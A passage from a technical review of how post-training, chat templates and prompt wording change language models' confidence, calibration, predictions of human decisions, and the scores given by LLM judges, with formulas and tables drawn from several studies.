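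The share of pairs that the models ranked correctly was much steadier, at 73% in both formats for the base model and 77% and 78% for the post-trained one. The post-trained model always beat its own base model, but the ranking across sizes was less stable. In plain text, the post-trained 3-billion-parameter model was nearly tied with the 7-billion-parameter base model, trailing by 0.3 percentage points, but in the template it was 3.9 points ahead.

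### Calibration and its measures

Most research on how post-training changes probabilities is about calibration. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.7 are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

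Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are their accuracy and average confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose that three models each get 70 of 100 questions right:

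| Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every question | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 on every question | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 on 50 questions (45 right), 0.5 on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 |

The last two models have the same ECE, but the third is more useful because its confidence shows which answers are doubtful. This earns a model a better Brier score, but so does getting more questions right, so a change in the Brier score isn't necessarily a change in calibration.

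Early studies of multiple-choice questions found that base models' probabilities for the answer letters were often well calibrated, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback often damaged this calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) traces these findings to Kadavath and colleagues and to OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report.

### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

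The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, but a model can word the same answer to an open question in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 replies to each open question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They then checked whether that group's answer was right.

Nobody trains base models to be calibrated in this sense, so it needs an explanation. Suppose that on questions where the largest group $G$ has a 70% share, its answer is right only 60% of the time. We could improve the model by making every reply $z$ in that group less probable:

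$$\tilde p(z\mid x)\propto p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau\,\mathbf 1[z\in G]}$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[z\in G]$ is 1 for replies in the group and 0 for the rest. With $\tau=-0.44$, the group's share falls to 60%, and the average log loss, which pretraining minimizes, falls by about 0.02. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

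The rest of the argument is plausible but not fully proved. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This adjustment should be easy to learn if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. That estimate doesn't require identifying the right answer.

The account implies that calibration can break when a model is trained on something other than log loss, or when it can't predict its own answer at the start because it reasons at length first. More than 650 experiments with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters largely support this. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

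The researchers could compare stages of post-training for one model, Mistral-7B. Supervised fine-tuning, which still minimizes log loss on example replies, left calibration mostly intact. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, then badly damaged calibration.

Reasoning before answering made base models underconfident on grade-school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up much less than 100% of the sampled answers. The same models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence.

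These experiments don't isolate the effect of the weights, because the post-trained models also received extra instructions about the answer format. We also can't assume from the theory that a base model stays calibrated inside a chat template. The theory applies to prompts that resemble the pretraining text, and a base model may have seen few chat markers or none.

### Three conditions on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the template separately. They gave MMLU questions to six pairs of base and post-trained models and read the probabilities of the four answer letters. These are the calibration errors, in percentage points:

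| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

On average, post-training raised the error by 13.1 points and the chat template added another 2.7. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause of miscalibration. That holds for Qwen and Gemma but not for Llama. In the larger Llama model, the template added slightly more than post-training did, and in the smaller one the two effects were about equal. Gemma 3 4B alone accounts for 41% of the total increase from post-training.

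The base models never answered in a template, so we can't tell from these data whether post-training and the template interact as they do in Qwen2.5. If the base models' average error in a template were 8.9 points, the effects of post-training and the template would be additive. If it were 6.2, the template would increase error only in post-trained models. If it were 20, the template alone could account for most of the increase in error.

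The wording changed along with the template. The plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", as a textbook might, whereas the chat prompt contains an instruction to answer the question. The 2.7 points therefore include the effects of both the template and the new instruction.

The sample may also have been small. Fifteen of the paper's eighteen accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that most runs used 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about five points by chance. Most of the base models' ECEs are close to that, and the effect of post-training is much larger. The template's effect is hard to distinguish from noise in any one model, but it has the same direction in all six.

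The paper describes scoring all four options, but its reported errors seem to cover only the most probable one. Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of questions correctly in its chat template. If it had put all its probability on one option each time, its error would have been 42 points for that option alone and 21 points over all four.

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options as a proposed answer and asked for the model's confidence in it. They used P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". These are the average calibration errors:

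| Measure of confidence | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Phrase | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

Post-training increased the average error on all three measures. Its effect on grammar in FreqBLiMP was less consistent, with Gemma's accuracy falling on one readout and rising on another. The template raised the P(True) error in three models and lowered it in the other three.

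### The same answer in two roles

A template also assigns each piece of text to a speaker. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the effect of this by placing a proposed answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. On all three measures, all six models were more confident on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for phrases. The differences for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were in the same direction but smaller, at 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

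Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and still ranged from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message.

The researchers call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that models implicitly trust whatever they have generated. But the models did not generate the answers in this experiment. The researchers inserted all four options in turn, including those that a model would never have chosen. The answer's place in the conversation raised confidence, and the wording may also have contributed, since one prompt has "your answer" where the other has "the answer". The pattern also appeared on three tasks with no listed options, so it isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

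Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking how confident it is. This reduces calibration error, but so would almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence. To show that the move produces better judgments, they would need to show that the model's confidence then separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. With the same weights and template, moving the answer from one role to the other changed P(True) by 16 points on average. This result matters more for measurement, because it shows that "P(True) in the chat template" does not fully describe a readout.

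### A change of scale or of construct?

Higher confidence doesn't have to mean that a readout reflects something new. A format may simply shift and stretch the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'}=a+b\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the confidence in plain text and $c'$ the confidence in the template. If $b$ isn't 1, metric invariance fails, and if $a$ isn't 0, scalar invariance fails, but a conversion between the two scales corrects for both.

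Suppose that a template triples the log-odds, so that $a=0$ and $b=3$. The table compares this with a template that produces the same three confidences for different questions:

| Question | Plain text | Log-odds tripled | Order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The last two columns have the same average confidence. Dividing the log-odds by three restores the original values in the first of them. In the second, it gives 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60, and no choice of $a$ and positive $b$ would restore the original order.

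A researcher can test this by estimating $a$ and $b$ on half of the questions, using them to convert the template's confidences on the other half, and comparing the results with the plain-text confidences question by question. If the remaining differences are no larger than those between two wordings of the same prompt, a change of scale can explain the shift. If they are larger, or if the questions' ranking by confidence has changed by more than noise would produce, something else has changed too. The template may have made particular questions harder, which is DIF, without changing the construct.

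Recalibrating each format against the right answers is not enough, because both formats could then have an ECE near zero even if the model is confident about different questions in each.

The MMLU results rule out a pure rescaling for some models. Multiplying all the log-probabilities by the same positive constant can't change which option is most probable. Yet the template, with its new instruction, raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 69.8% to 73.0%, so the top option must have changed on at least 3% of the questions. Rescaling can't reverse the order of two replies either, but the template raised the share of pairs that the post-trained Qwen2.5-3B ranked correctly from 72.3% to 77.2%, so the order must have reversed for nearly 5% of them. These are minimums because changes in opposite directions cancel. They don't show how much of the shift a rescaling would explain for the remaining questions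 and pairs.

Over longer texts, post-training resembles lowering the sampling temperature, which multiplies every log-odds by the same factor. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured models' entropy (their average uncertainty as they generate text) and their log loss on human-written text. Lowering the temperature of base models and instruction tuning both reduced entropy and raised log loss. But the best temperature was similar for models of different sizes, while the effect of instruction tuning varied between them, so a correction estimated on one model may not fit another. These averages also can't show whether post-training changed the order of individual continuations.

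### Drawing answers from a stated distribution

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to produce answers at random with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual probabilities. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 attempts, an error of 0.30.

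One change of temperature would not correct GPT-4o. If the two most probable answers differ by $g$ in log-probability and should have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the temperature needed is

$$T=\frac{g}{\log(p_1/p_2)}$$

For the 70/30 request, $g$ was 14.75, so $T$ would have to be about 17. For a request with five options, the top two at 40% and 30%, $T$ would have to be at least 56. When the model was supposed to choose equally between 1 and 5, $g$ was 9.2, and no finite temperature reduces a gap to zero. This is good evidence that a single rescaling can't explain the difference between the requested probabilities and GPT-4o's, but the experiment can't show what post-training changed, because GPT-4o has no public base version to compare it with.

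For that, Jang and colleagues turned to open models. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version to obtain the tuning update, then added different fractions $\alpha$ of the update to the base model:

$$\theta_\alpha=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

The prompt was always in plain text with three worked examples, so only the weights changed. These are the averages over five requested distributions:

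| Fraction of the update | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, error | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| OLMo-2, probability of top answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5, error | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5, probability of top answer | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The error grew almost steadily with the size of the update and kept growing past $\alpha=1$, which corresponds to the released models. Further pretraining on text without instructions did not increase the error in Qwen2.5-Coder, which had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than its base model's.

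The tuned models also answered in their chat templates. The error rose from 0.46 in plain text to 0.54 in the template for Qwen2.5, and was almost unchanged at 0.32 for OLMo-2. In Qwen2.5, the change of weights thus accounts for about three quarters of the total increase, and the change of format for the rest. The change of format again involved more than the template, because the chat prompts had no worked examples. As with MMLU, the base models did not answer in a template.

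Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the OLMo-2 figure from 0.24 to 0.32, and later stages of training raised it to 0.44. This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning left Mistral's calibration mostly intact, because a model can be calibrated about facts and still fail to follow an instruction to answer at random.

The model fails even though it has the information it needs. GPT-4o's average error was 0.03 when Jang and colleagues asked it to list 20 draws at once or to write down the probabilities, but 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time. A researcher who read only the probability of the next answer would conclude that the model had ignored the requested distribution.

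### Predicting what people do

The largest crossed comparison measures models against human behavior. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. People bargained over money, decided whether to trust a seller, negotiated a price, or played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other player was always a language model or a strategy derived from one, though participants did not know this for certain.

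Each prompt contained the rules and the game's history up to a decision, then the beginning of a structured answer. The readout was the option probability of accepting, buying or cooperating. The researchers coded each actual decision as 1 or 0. For each pair of models and type of game, the winner was the model whose probabilities had the higher Pearson correlation with these decisions. The researchers excluded comparisons in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers or both correlations were below 0.3.

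Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons (91%, or 9.7 to 1) when they received plain text and post-trained models received their templates. They won 83% (5.0 to 1) when both received plain text, and 84% (5.3 to 1) when both received the template, which the base models had not been trained on. Matching each model with its usual format therefore exaggerated the base models' advantage somewhat, but most of the advantage came from the weights.

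The wording mattered little as long as the models gave a permitted answer. Across ten versions of the prompt, including ones that told the model to be selfish or to predict what a person would do, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. Four other versions produced too little usable data. Without the structured beginning of the answer, the base models' probability on the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

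Post-trained models did better in simpler situations. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. They also won more often in the first round of the longer games:

| Game | First round: base wins, post-trained wins | Later rounds: base wins, post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32, 61 | 82, 4 |
| Negotiation | 33, 39 | 56, 1 |
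| Persuasion | 23, 30 | 31, 8 |

Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing approved behavior from actual behavior. Post-training rewards replies that raters like. In an idealized version of reward training, the final probability of a reply depends on its original probability $\pi_0$, its reward $r$, and the strength $\beta$ of the penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

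Post-training lowers the probability that a model assigns to actions raters dislike, such as retaliation and bluffing. People take these actions more often as a game goes on, so post-trained models predict the later rounds worse.

For a choice between $y_1$ and $y_2$, the formula adds $(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta$ to the log-odds. For post-training to change only the scale of the log-odds, this amount would have to be proportional to the original log-odds in every situation. We have no reason to expect raters' approval to follow that pattern, so on this account post-training should also change the order of the predictions.

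However, "normative" here can mean either the textbook answer or the conduct people approve of. In the study's one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Their average correlation with it was 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models. But in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, while raters who value cooperation would presumably approve of cooperating. The higher correlation therefore fits a preference for textbook answers better than a preference for approved conduct.

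A more technical objection is that post-training makes probabilities more extreme, which alone can lower a Pearson correlation. Suppose that people accept five equally common kinds of offer 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and that the base model predicts these rates exactly. Its predictions then have a correlation of 0.57 with individual decisions. Tripling the log-odds lowers the correlation to 0.55, and then adding 6 lowers it to 0.41, although the order of the predictions never changes. Because the researchers counted wins, even the drop to 0.55 would count as a loss for the post-trained model.

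The larger gaps are harder to attribute entirely to sharpening. In bargaining, the base models' median advantage in correlation ranged from 0.22 for the smallest models to 0.36 for the largest, and in negotiation from 0.35 to 0.43. In the example, no change that preserves the order of the predictions could lower the correlation by more than 0.17. Real data allow larger drops, because an extreme transformation can leave nearly all predictions at 0 or 1 and only a handful of decisions distinct. Sharpening could easily explain the whole gap in the repeated matrix games, where the median advantage was only 0.04 to 0.11.

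If post-training only sharpened probabilities, base models should also have predicted one-shot games and lotteries better. The target there was the proportion of people who made each choice rather than individual decisions, but sharpening also lowers the correlation with these proportions, from 1.00 to 0.97 in the example. Post-trained models predicted the proportions better, so their predictions probably contained better information about these choices.

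The first-round results address the objection more directly because they come from the same games, with decisions still scored as 1 or 0. But only the bargaining result is clearly distinguishable from chance, and the 120 pairs come from just 23 families. Sharpening might also increase with the length of the history in the prompt, which would produce the same reversal after the first round. The reversals therefore rule out uniform sharpening but not sharpening that depends on the prompt.

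Researchers could settle this by computing a measure that uses only the order of the predictions, such as AUC, separately for each round. If base models still scored much higher in the later rounds, post-training must have changed which decisions the models rank as more likely, and no rescaling of their probabilities could undo that.

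## Language models as evaluators: how scores depend on the prompt

When a model's exam scores change with the chat template, we can't tell whether the questions have become harder or the model less able. Scores from an LLM judge are less ambiguous because the judge grades a fixed text, whose quality doesn't depend on the judge's prompt. If the same thousand summaries average 4.2 under one prompt and 3.6 under another, the difference must come from the grading. But we still have to find out whether the judge is grading the same property more strictly or grading a different property.

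### Three ways to read a score

An evaluator can take the most probable score (the mode), average the permitted scores weighted by their probabilities (the mean), or have the judge write out its reasoning before it gives a score. Suppose that a judge gives two texts these probabilities on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
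| Text B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.50 |

The texts tie by mode, but A is well ahead by mean because its second most probable score is 5, while B's is 3.

Reasoning before scoring changes the distribution over scores. Once the judge has written that a text is sound but leaves out a date, it may put 98% of its probability on a score of 4, so the mean hardly differs from the mode. To recover the lost uncertainty, the evaluator would have to sample many chains of reasoning and average their scores.

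Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these readouts on pairs of replies for which people had already chosen the better one. Their judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, though these cases overlap heavily, since they combine the same four judges and two benchmarks in different ways. On one benchmark, RewardBench, the judges had these accuracies when they scored each reply separately from 1 to 9:

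| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

When the judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean of each score distribution, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning narrowed the distributions. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores averaged 10% of the scale's length without reasoning and 4% with it. But when the judges chose the better reply without scoring either, reasoning mostly helped, especially for the small models. Wang and colleagues also tried only one reasoning prompt for each task and didn't average over many chains of reasoning, so their results don't show that reasoning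 harms judges in general.

The mean's advantage comes almost entirely from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right reply in 72% of those. A tie earns half a point, so breaking these ties adds $0.17\times(0.72-0.50)$, or 3.7 of the mean's 4.0-percentage-point advantage. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. The mean therefore seems to measure the same judgment more finely.

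All four judges are obsolete. The 2026 studies discussed below used written scores or verdicts, so they don't test whether the mean still has this advantage.

The mean ranks texts better than the mode, but it depends on how sharp the distribution is. If a chat template tripled every difference in log-probability between scores, the means of texts A and B would become 4.28 and 3.74, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.85 to 0.54. Both modes would stay at 4. Sharpening doesn't change the mode, but the mode can jump a whole point when the probabilities of 4 and 5 go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, a change that moves the mean by only 0.02.

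Probabilities can also preserve information that a judge's verdicts lose. Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two replies was better, or whether they tied, and repeated the question with the replies swapped. Combining the most probable verdict from each order gave an accuracy of 56.7%, while averaging the probabilities across the two orders before choosing the most probable verdict gave 73.1%. As with the Ukrainian sentence pairs, a judge that changes its answer with the order may still favor the better option on average.

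### The graded response model

To separate the quality of a text from the effect of the judge's prompt, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the graded response model. This model extends the two-parameter logistic model from right-or-wrong answers to ordered grades. It assumes that under prompt variant $p$, the judge forms an impression of text $j$ that equals the text's quality $\theta_j$ plus random noise. The grade depends on how many thresholds the impression passes. With logistic noise, the probability of a grade of at least $k$ is

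$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k\mid\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

The discrimination $\alpha_p$ is high when there is little noise, and the threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring $k or higher$. The probability of exactly $k$ is the probability of at least $k$ minus that of at least $k+1$. Each variant has its own discrimination and thresholds, but all variants share the same $\theta_j$. In measurement invariance terms, this is a within-model design in which texts are the objects measured and prompts are the indicators.

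Take a text with a quality of 1 and two prompts with a discrimination of 2:

| Prompt | Threshold for a 4 | Threshold for a 5 | P(4 or 5) | P(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

An evaluator who accepts texts graded 4 or higher would accept this text 73% of the time with the original prompt and 50% with the paraphrase. The paraphrase makes the judge stricter by the same amount with every text, so the ranking by expected grade doesn't change.

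Choi and colleagues had seven judges grade news summaries, dialogue replies, answers to user requests, and generated images on a total of 20 criteria. Besides the original prompt, they used one with typos in a few words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms, such as "assess" for "evaluate".

Their first measure of consistency starts with the texts that received the same grade. For each prompt, they computed how much the estimated quality varied within each grade and averaged this over the grades. The coefficient of variation $C_V$ is the standard deviation of these averages across the four prompts, divided by their mean:

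$$C_V=\frac{\sigma_V}{\mu_V}$$

They regard values up to 0.1 as acceptable. The second measure, marginal reliability, is the share of variance in the quality estimates $\hat\theta_j$ that reflects differences between texts and not the estimates' own uncertainty $\sigma_j^2$:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)+E[\sigma_j^2]}$$

Here the standard is 0.7. The largest judge from each of the four model families met both standards on these numbers of criteria:

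| Judge | Summaries (4 criteria) | Dialogue (5) | Answers (5) | Images (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even GPT-4o met both standards on only 6 of the 20 criteria. The images had the worst prompt consistency, with a $C_V$ of 0.16 to 1.32, but very high marginal reliability, between 0.80 and 0.96. Choi and colleagues conclude that judging images is inherently more sensitive to wording. The rating scale may partly explain this, because images had 11 possible grades and texts had two to five. With more grades, each grade contains fewer cases and its variance is harder to estimate.

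They also report that larger judges were more consistent on text, but the pattern is uneven. For the fluency of summaries, $C_V$ was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini, but for coherence it was 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini. The evidence for their advice to have judges reason before grading is also mixed. In a follow-up on dialogue, adding reasoning to detailed instructions raised $C_V$ on all five criteria for three of the seven judges.

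A low $C_V$ doesn't guarantee that a text gets the same grade under every prompt. Suppose a paraphrase lowers every grade by one point, so grades of 2 to 5 become 1 to 4. Texts that shared a grade still share one, so the variation within grades stays the same and the paraphrase adds nothing to $C_V$. The measure therefore misses a uniform shift in thresholds, the change that matters most to someone who accepts or rejects texts at a fixed grade.

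### One quality or several?

The graded response model assumes that all variants measure one quality of each text. Choi and colleagues argue that several variants jointly determine $\theta_j$, because there are more ratings than unknowns. Their argument shows that they can estimate a single quality, but not that the variants measure only one.

Grades under the original prompt might depend on accuracy, while grades under a new version depend equally on accuracy and style. The measurement model could still fit reasonably well by giving the new version a lower discrimination and treating style as noise. The new version would then look like a less precise test of accuracy, even though it measures both accuracy and style.

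A better check would fit one quality to the grades from several plain-text wordings and another to the grades from several chat wordings. If the two qualities correlate at close to one, a single quality explains both sets of grades.

Even if scores agreed across prompts, that wouldn't show that they measure the intended quality. In Choi and colleagues' image data, the judges had high marginal reliability, but the correlations between their scores and human ratings were close to zero. For text, the correlations were about 0.2 to 0.5. The researchers suggest that the image judges were assessing different aspects of quality than people do.

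Choi and colleagues limit their consistency test to small edits. Rewriting whole sentences, reordering the grading criteria or changing the framing creates, in their view, "a new measurement instrument" that needs its own test. Moving a judge from plain text to a chat template seems at least as large a change as reordering the criteria, so a judge's low sensitivity to typos and synonyms is no reason to treat the two formats as interchangeable.

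### Score ranges and rubric order

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, changed only the range of numbers that a judge could use. GPT-5-mini wrote answers to questions from several benchmarks and then graded those same answers on 13 ranges, which the researchers converted to a common scale from 0 to 100. These are some of the results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests:

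| Range given to the judge | Average after conversion | Scores more than 10 points from the 0–5 result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | – |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 6.6% |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 7.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 23.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 28.8% |

Few evaluators would choose the last two ranges, but even the two most ordinary ones differ by 4.1 points on average, which could easily exceed the gap between two competing models.

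On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini's most frequent score was 7.0, which it gave in 58.5% of cases across six benchmarks. That converts to 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, its most frequent score was 5.0, which converts to 100. GPT-5-mini apparently chose a familiar round number near the top of the range, whether or not it was the maximum. After conversion, an average of 81.5% of the scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale across the six benchmarks differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–100 scale.

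Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer brought scores closer to the 0–5 result, but more so on mathematics problems than on Arena-Hard. With a range of 6.2 to 7.2, 64.8% of scores on mathematics problems differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points without this instruction, compared with 3.2% with it. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to apply than "correct".

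The 0–5 scale isn't a gold standard either, since 78.9% of the answers tied at the maximum. A scale with more numbers doesn't necessarily reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues extended their scale from 1–9 to 1–99, the share of pairs on which GPT-4o's most probable scores tied rose slightly, from 17% to 20%.

Judges differ greatly in how much the scoring range affects their scores, and a judge's sensitivity to the range is a poor guide to how well it grades. When Kim and colleagues changed the range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 on science and mathematics questions, 94.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's scores changed by more than 10 points, compared with only 15.7% of Qwen3-8B's. But Llama was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.888 compared with Qwen's 0.841. Each judge has only one AUC, so we can't tell from these figures whether changing the range affected how it ranked the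 answers.

The layout of the grading instructions matters too. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five judges whose prompt contained a rubric, which is a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means. The judges wrote feedback before each score. On a benchmark of 2,780 responses with human ratings, GPT-4o gave these results:

| Change to the rubric | Scores that changed | Rank correlation with human scores |
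|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.567 |
| Described from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 |
| Described in random order | 22.6% | 0.595 |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 0.563 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 |

Reversing the rubric changed almost a quarter of the scores by an average of 1.2 points, but agreement with people stayed about the same. The steady agreement is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it seems, because two sets of scores can agree equally well with people and still rank many texts differently.

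Flip rates like these may also exaggerate how much the underlying distribution moved, since a tiny change in probabilities can shift a written score by a whole point. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as a reversed rubric or letter grades, but the gains are small and vary from judge to judge. Smaller judges were generally less stable. Reversing the rubric changed 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's scores on this benchmark.

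Adding a model answer worth 5 points to the prompt changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores, more than any of the changes in the table. It also brought the scores closer to human ratings, so the changes were not just noise. Because a model answer gives the judge new information, an evaluator should treat grading with and without one as two protocols.

### Rankings and cutoffs

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives much better evidence that rankings can stay similar when the prompt changes. Two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems with three prompts. One asked for a score from 1 to 10, another asked for a score from 0 to 7, and the third asked only whether the solution was correct. Each solution's score was the average of 64 judgments. The rank correlations between prompts ranged from 0.912 to 0.961.

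If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.95 would mean that two prompts ordered about 10% of pairs differently, and 0.91 would mean about 13%. Most of these pairs would be close in quality. Averaging probably raised the correlations a great deal. A single answer to the third prompt can only be "correct" or "incorrect", but the share of "correct" answers among 64 can rank solutions finely, much as a mean score does. An evaluator who asks for one judgment per text should expect lower correlations. The comparison also left out the study's two Qwen3 judges, which gave most solutions scores close to 10, leaving less room to rank them.

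A stable ranking can still be wrong. With its main prompt, GPT-OSS-120B separated correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUC of only 0.71, so it ranked the incorrect solution higher in about 29% of pairs, counting each tie as half. Repeating the judgment doesn't remove errors that recur in every run. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that a majority vote of five runs raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a set of difficult comparisons only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The errors of repeated runs by the Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 or more, so five votes carried about as much information as 1.05 independent ones.

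On this evidence, an evaluator can rank texts that clearly differ in quality, even if a colleague would have used a different scale. The evaluator can also reasonably compare two models' average scores if the judge grades both with the same prompt, unless the prompt favors one model's style. For example, a chat template that raised the grades of long answers more than those of short ones could reverse the ranking of a wordy model and a concise one. The evaluator can test for this form of differential item functioning (DIF) by comparing the grades of long and short answers that people consider equally good.

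A cutoff chosen for one prompt is not safe to reuse with another. A rule such as "accept anything above 85 out of 100" would accept an answer scored 5.0 on the 0–5 range but reject the same answer scored 7.0 on the 6.2–7.2 range, because those scores convert to 100 and 80. Whenever the template, rubric or range changes, the evaluator has to reset the cutoff using texts that people have graded.

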